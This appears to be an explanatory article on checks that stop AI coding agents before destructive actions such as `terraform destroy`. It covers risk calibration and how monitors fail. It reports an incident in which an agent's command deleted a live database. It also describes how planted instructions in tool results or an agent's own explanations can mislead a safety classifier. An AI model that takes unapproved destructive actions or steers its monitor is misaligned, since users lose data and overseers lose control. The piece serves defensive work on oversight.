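No matter where an error begins, it can't delete a database until the agent runs a command to delete it. A check on `terraform destroy` could have saved the DataTalks.Club database whether the original mistake was the missing state file or the unpacked archive. In the example with a 1% error rate, a gate that catches 80% of destructive actions lowers the rate to 0.2% whether the false belief arose at step 3 or step 300.

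There is also more time to prevent a destructive action than to rescue a failing task. In the runs Zhao and colleagues studied, the median gap between the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered was one step. But if an agent wrongly decides to delete a database, the database remains intact until the command runs, even if that is hours later.

Early errors are also hard to find. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of each run and judge whether it had already passed the point of no recovery. At best, it identified 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they reached it. Even with the complete record of a failed run, the method proposed in *TRAJDEBUG* picked the human-labelled critical step only 34% of the time on average. A gate only has to detect that the proposed action is wrong, not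 find the original mistake.

### When the reviewer shares the mistake

An agent or its user can recognise a wrong action only with evidence that contradicts the belief behind it. Grigorev was following the agent's work when it proposed `terraform destroy`, and he let the command run because the explanation seemed logical. He too believed that Terraform would delete only the duplicates. A Terraform plan, which lists changes before they happen, could have shown him that the command would also delete the live database. Since the incident, he has read every plan himself and run the commands by hand.

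A gate can catch far fewer destructive actions when its reviewer shares the agent's false beliefs. Suppose a reviewer stops 80% of destructive actions when it does not share the agent's false belief and none when it does. If it shares the belief half the time, it stops 40% overall. The error rate in the example then falls from 1% to 0.6%, rather than to 0.2%.

A second language model may share the agent's mistakes even if it works separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging answers from other systems made similar errors whether or not the judging models came from the same provider. A reviewer from another company may therefore help less than expected.

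Adding reviewers has limits for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. These studies tested judgements about text, so the figures may not apply to agents' commands. But one reviewer with better information is likely to be more useful than several who all read the same misleading account.

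### What a gate should see

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier because they could lead it to approve a bad action. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a resource definitely belonged to the agent.

The classifier doesn't see tool results either, mainly because attackers can plant instructions in them. But hiding tool results may also hide evidence that the agent overlooked, which the classifier could use to catch an honest mistake. In the DataTalks.Club case, reading the unpacked state file would have shown that it listed the live platform.

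The user's own words are almost always useful to a monitor. Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that saw only the agent's tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Zhao and colleagues found that their monitor detected more failures when it was given the task's requirements instead of only the task's name. Detection rose from 15% to 32% for failures caused by false assumptions, and from 3% to 22% for failures caused by ignored requirements.

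| Information | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Whether the user asked for the action | Requests can be ambiguous |
| Agent's explanation | Why the agent chose the action | May repeat a false belief |
| Tool results | Evidence the agent overlooked | May contain planted instructions |
| Gate's own lookup | What the action would affect now | Covers only facts that a system records |

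For a deletion, the last row is the most useful. The gate can request the cloud provider's record of the target in a fixed format, which gives an attacker little room to plant instructions. That record would not show what the user meant by "clean up", so the gate still needs the user's messages.

### Controlling risk over a whole trajectory

A reviewer who sees only an agent's final output can underestimate the risk, however carefully they check it. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, prove this for agents that look up documents and use tools before they answer. Let A be 1 if the system accepts a run and 0 if it does not. Let V be 1 if the final answer has a visible fault, and U be 1 if an earlier step has a fault, such as a wrong tool result. R is 1 if the run has either kind of fault. Writing E for the average over runs,

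E[A × R] = E[A × V] + E[A × (1 − V) × U].

The full risk is the share of all runs that the system accepts despite a fault. Suppose that out of 100 runs, the system accepts two with a visibly wrong answer and six more that look fine but are based on a wrong document. A check on final answers measures a risk of 2%, while the full risk is 8%. A better check could catch both visible failures and still miss the other six, unless the earlier faults affect the score it gives the answer.

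The proof is simple, and its definition of a fault is broad. An agent that reaches the right answer from the wrong document counts as faulty, even though it may do no harm. The result is more worrying for a delete command, which can look correct but name the wrong database.

To control the full risk, Opoku and Banahene give each step a risk score S_j between 0 and 1 and combine the scores of a run's T steps:

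S = 1 − (1 − S_1) × (1 − S_2) × … × (1 − S_T).

The system accepts a run if S is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by repeating a search or asking a person. To set the threshold, the developer takes n past runs in which people or reliable tests have identified the faults. The developer then chooses the highest threshold for which

(1 + accepted faulty runs) ÷ (n + 1)

is no greater than the target risk. With 99 past runs and a target of 8%, the threshold may let through at most seven faulty runs.

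The method guarantees that the expected risk on the next run stays within the target, apart from a small error that arises because the developer tests only a limited set of thresholds. This guarantee holds even if the steps are not independent, although the combined score looks like the formula for independent steps. The method treats each complete run as one observation and counts how many accepted runs were faulty, so the count remains valid even when a false belief at step 7 affects every later step.

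The guarantee requires the next run to be exchangeable with past ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of tasks, tools and users. Opoku and Banahene tested what happens when this condition fails by making the searches and tasks harder for a simple agent that searched public text passages and used a counting tool. The target risk was 8%, but checking only final answers gave a risk of 35.5%, and a fixed threshold on the whole trajectory gave 22.9%. Their full method, which adjusts for changing conditions, reduced the risk to 5.5%, but its guarantee under such changes is only approximate.

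The full method intervened in 86.4% of the harder tasks. The risk is the share of all runs that were both accepted and faulty, so it can be low mainly because the system accepted very few runs. If the reported risk of 5.5% uses that definition, about 40% of the accepted runs were faulty.

Rare destructive actions would require much more data. For a target of one in 1,000, a developer needs at least 999 past runs with reliable labels, and with exactly 999 the threshold must catch every faulty run among them. The check also has to happen before the destructive action. Opoku and Banahene include an alarm that can stop a run before it ends, but a threshold calibrated on completed runs applies to the whole record, including the last action. To prevent a deletion, a developer would have to calibrate the threshold on trajectories that end just before the delete command runs, and apply it at the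 same point.
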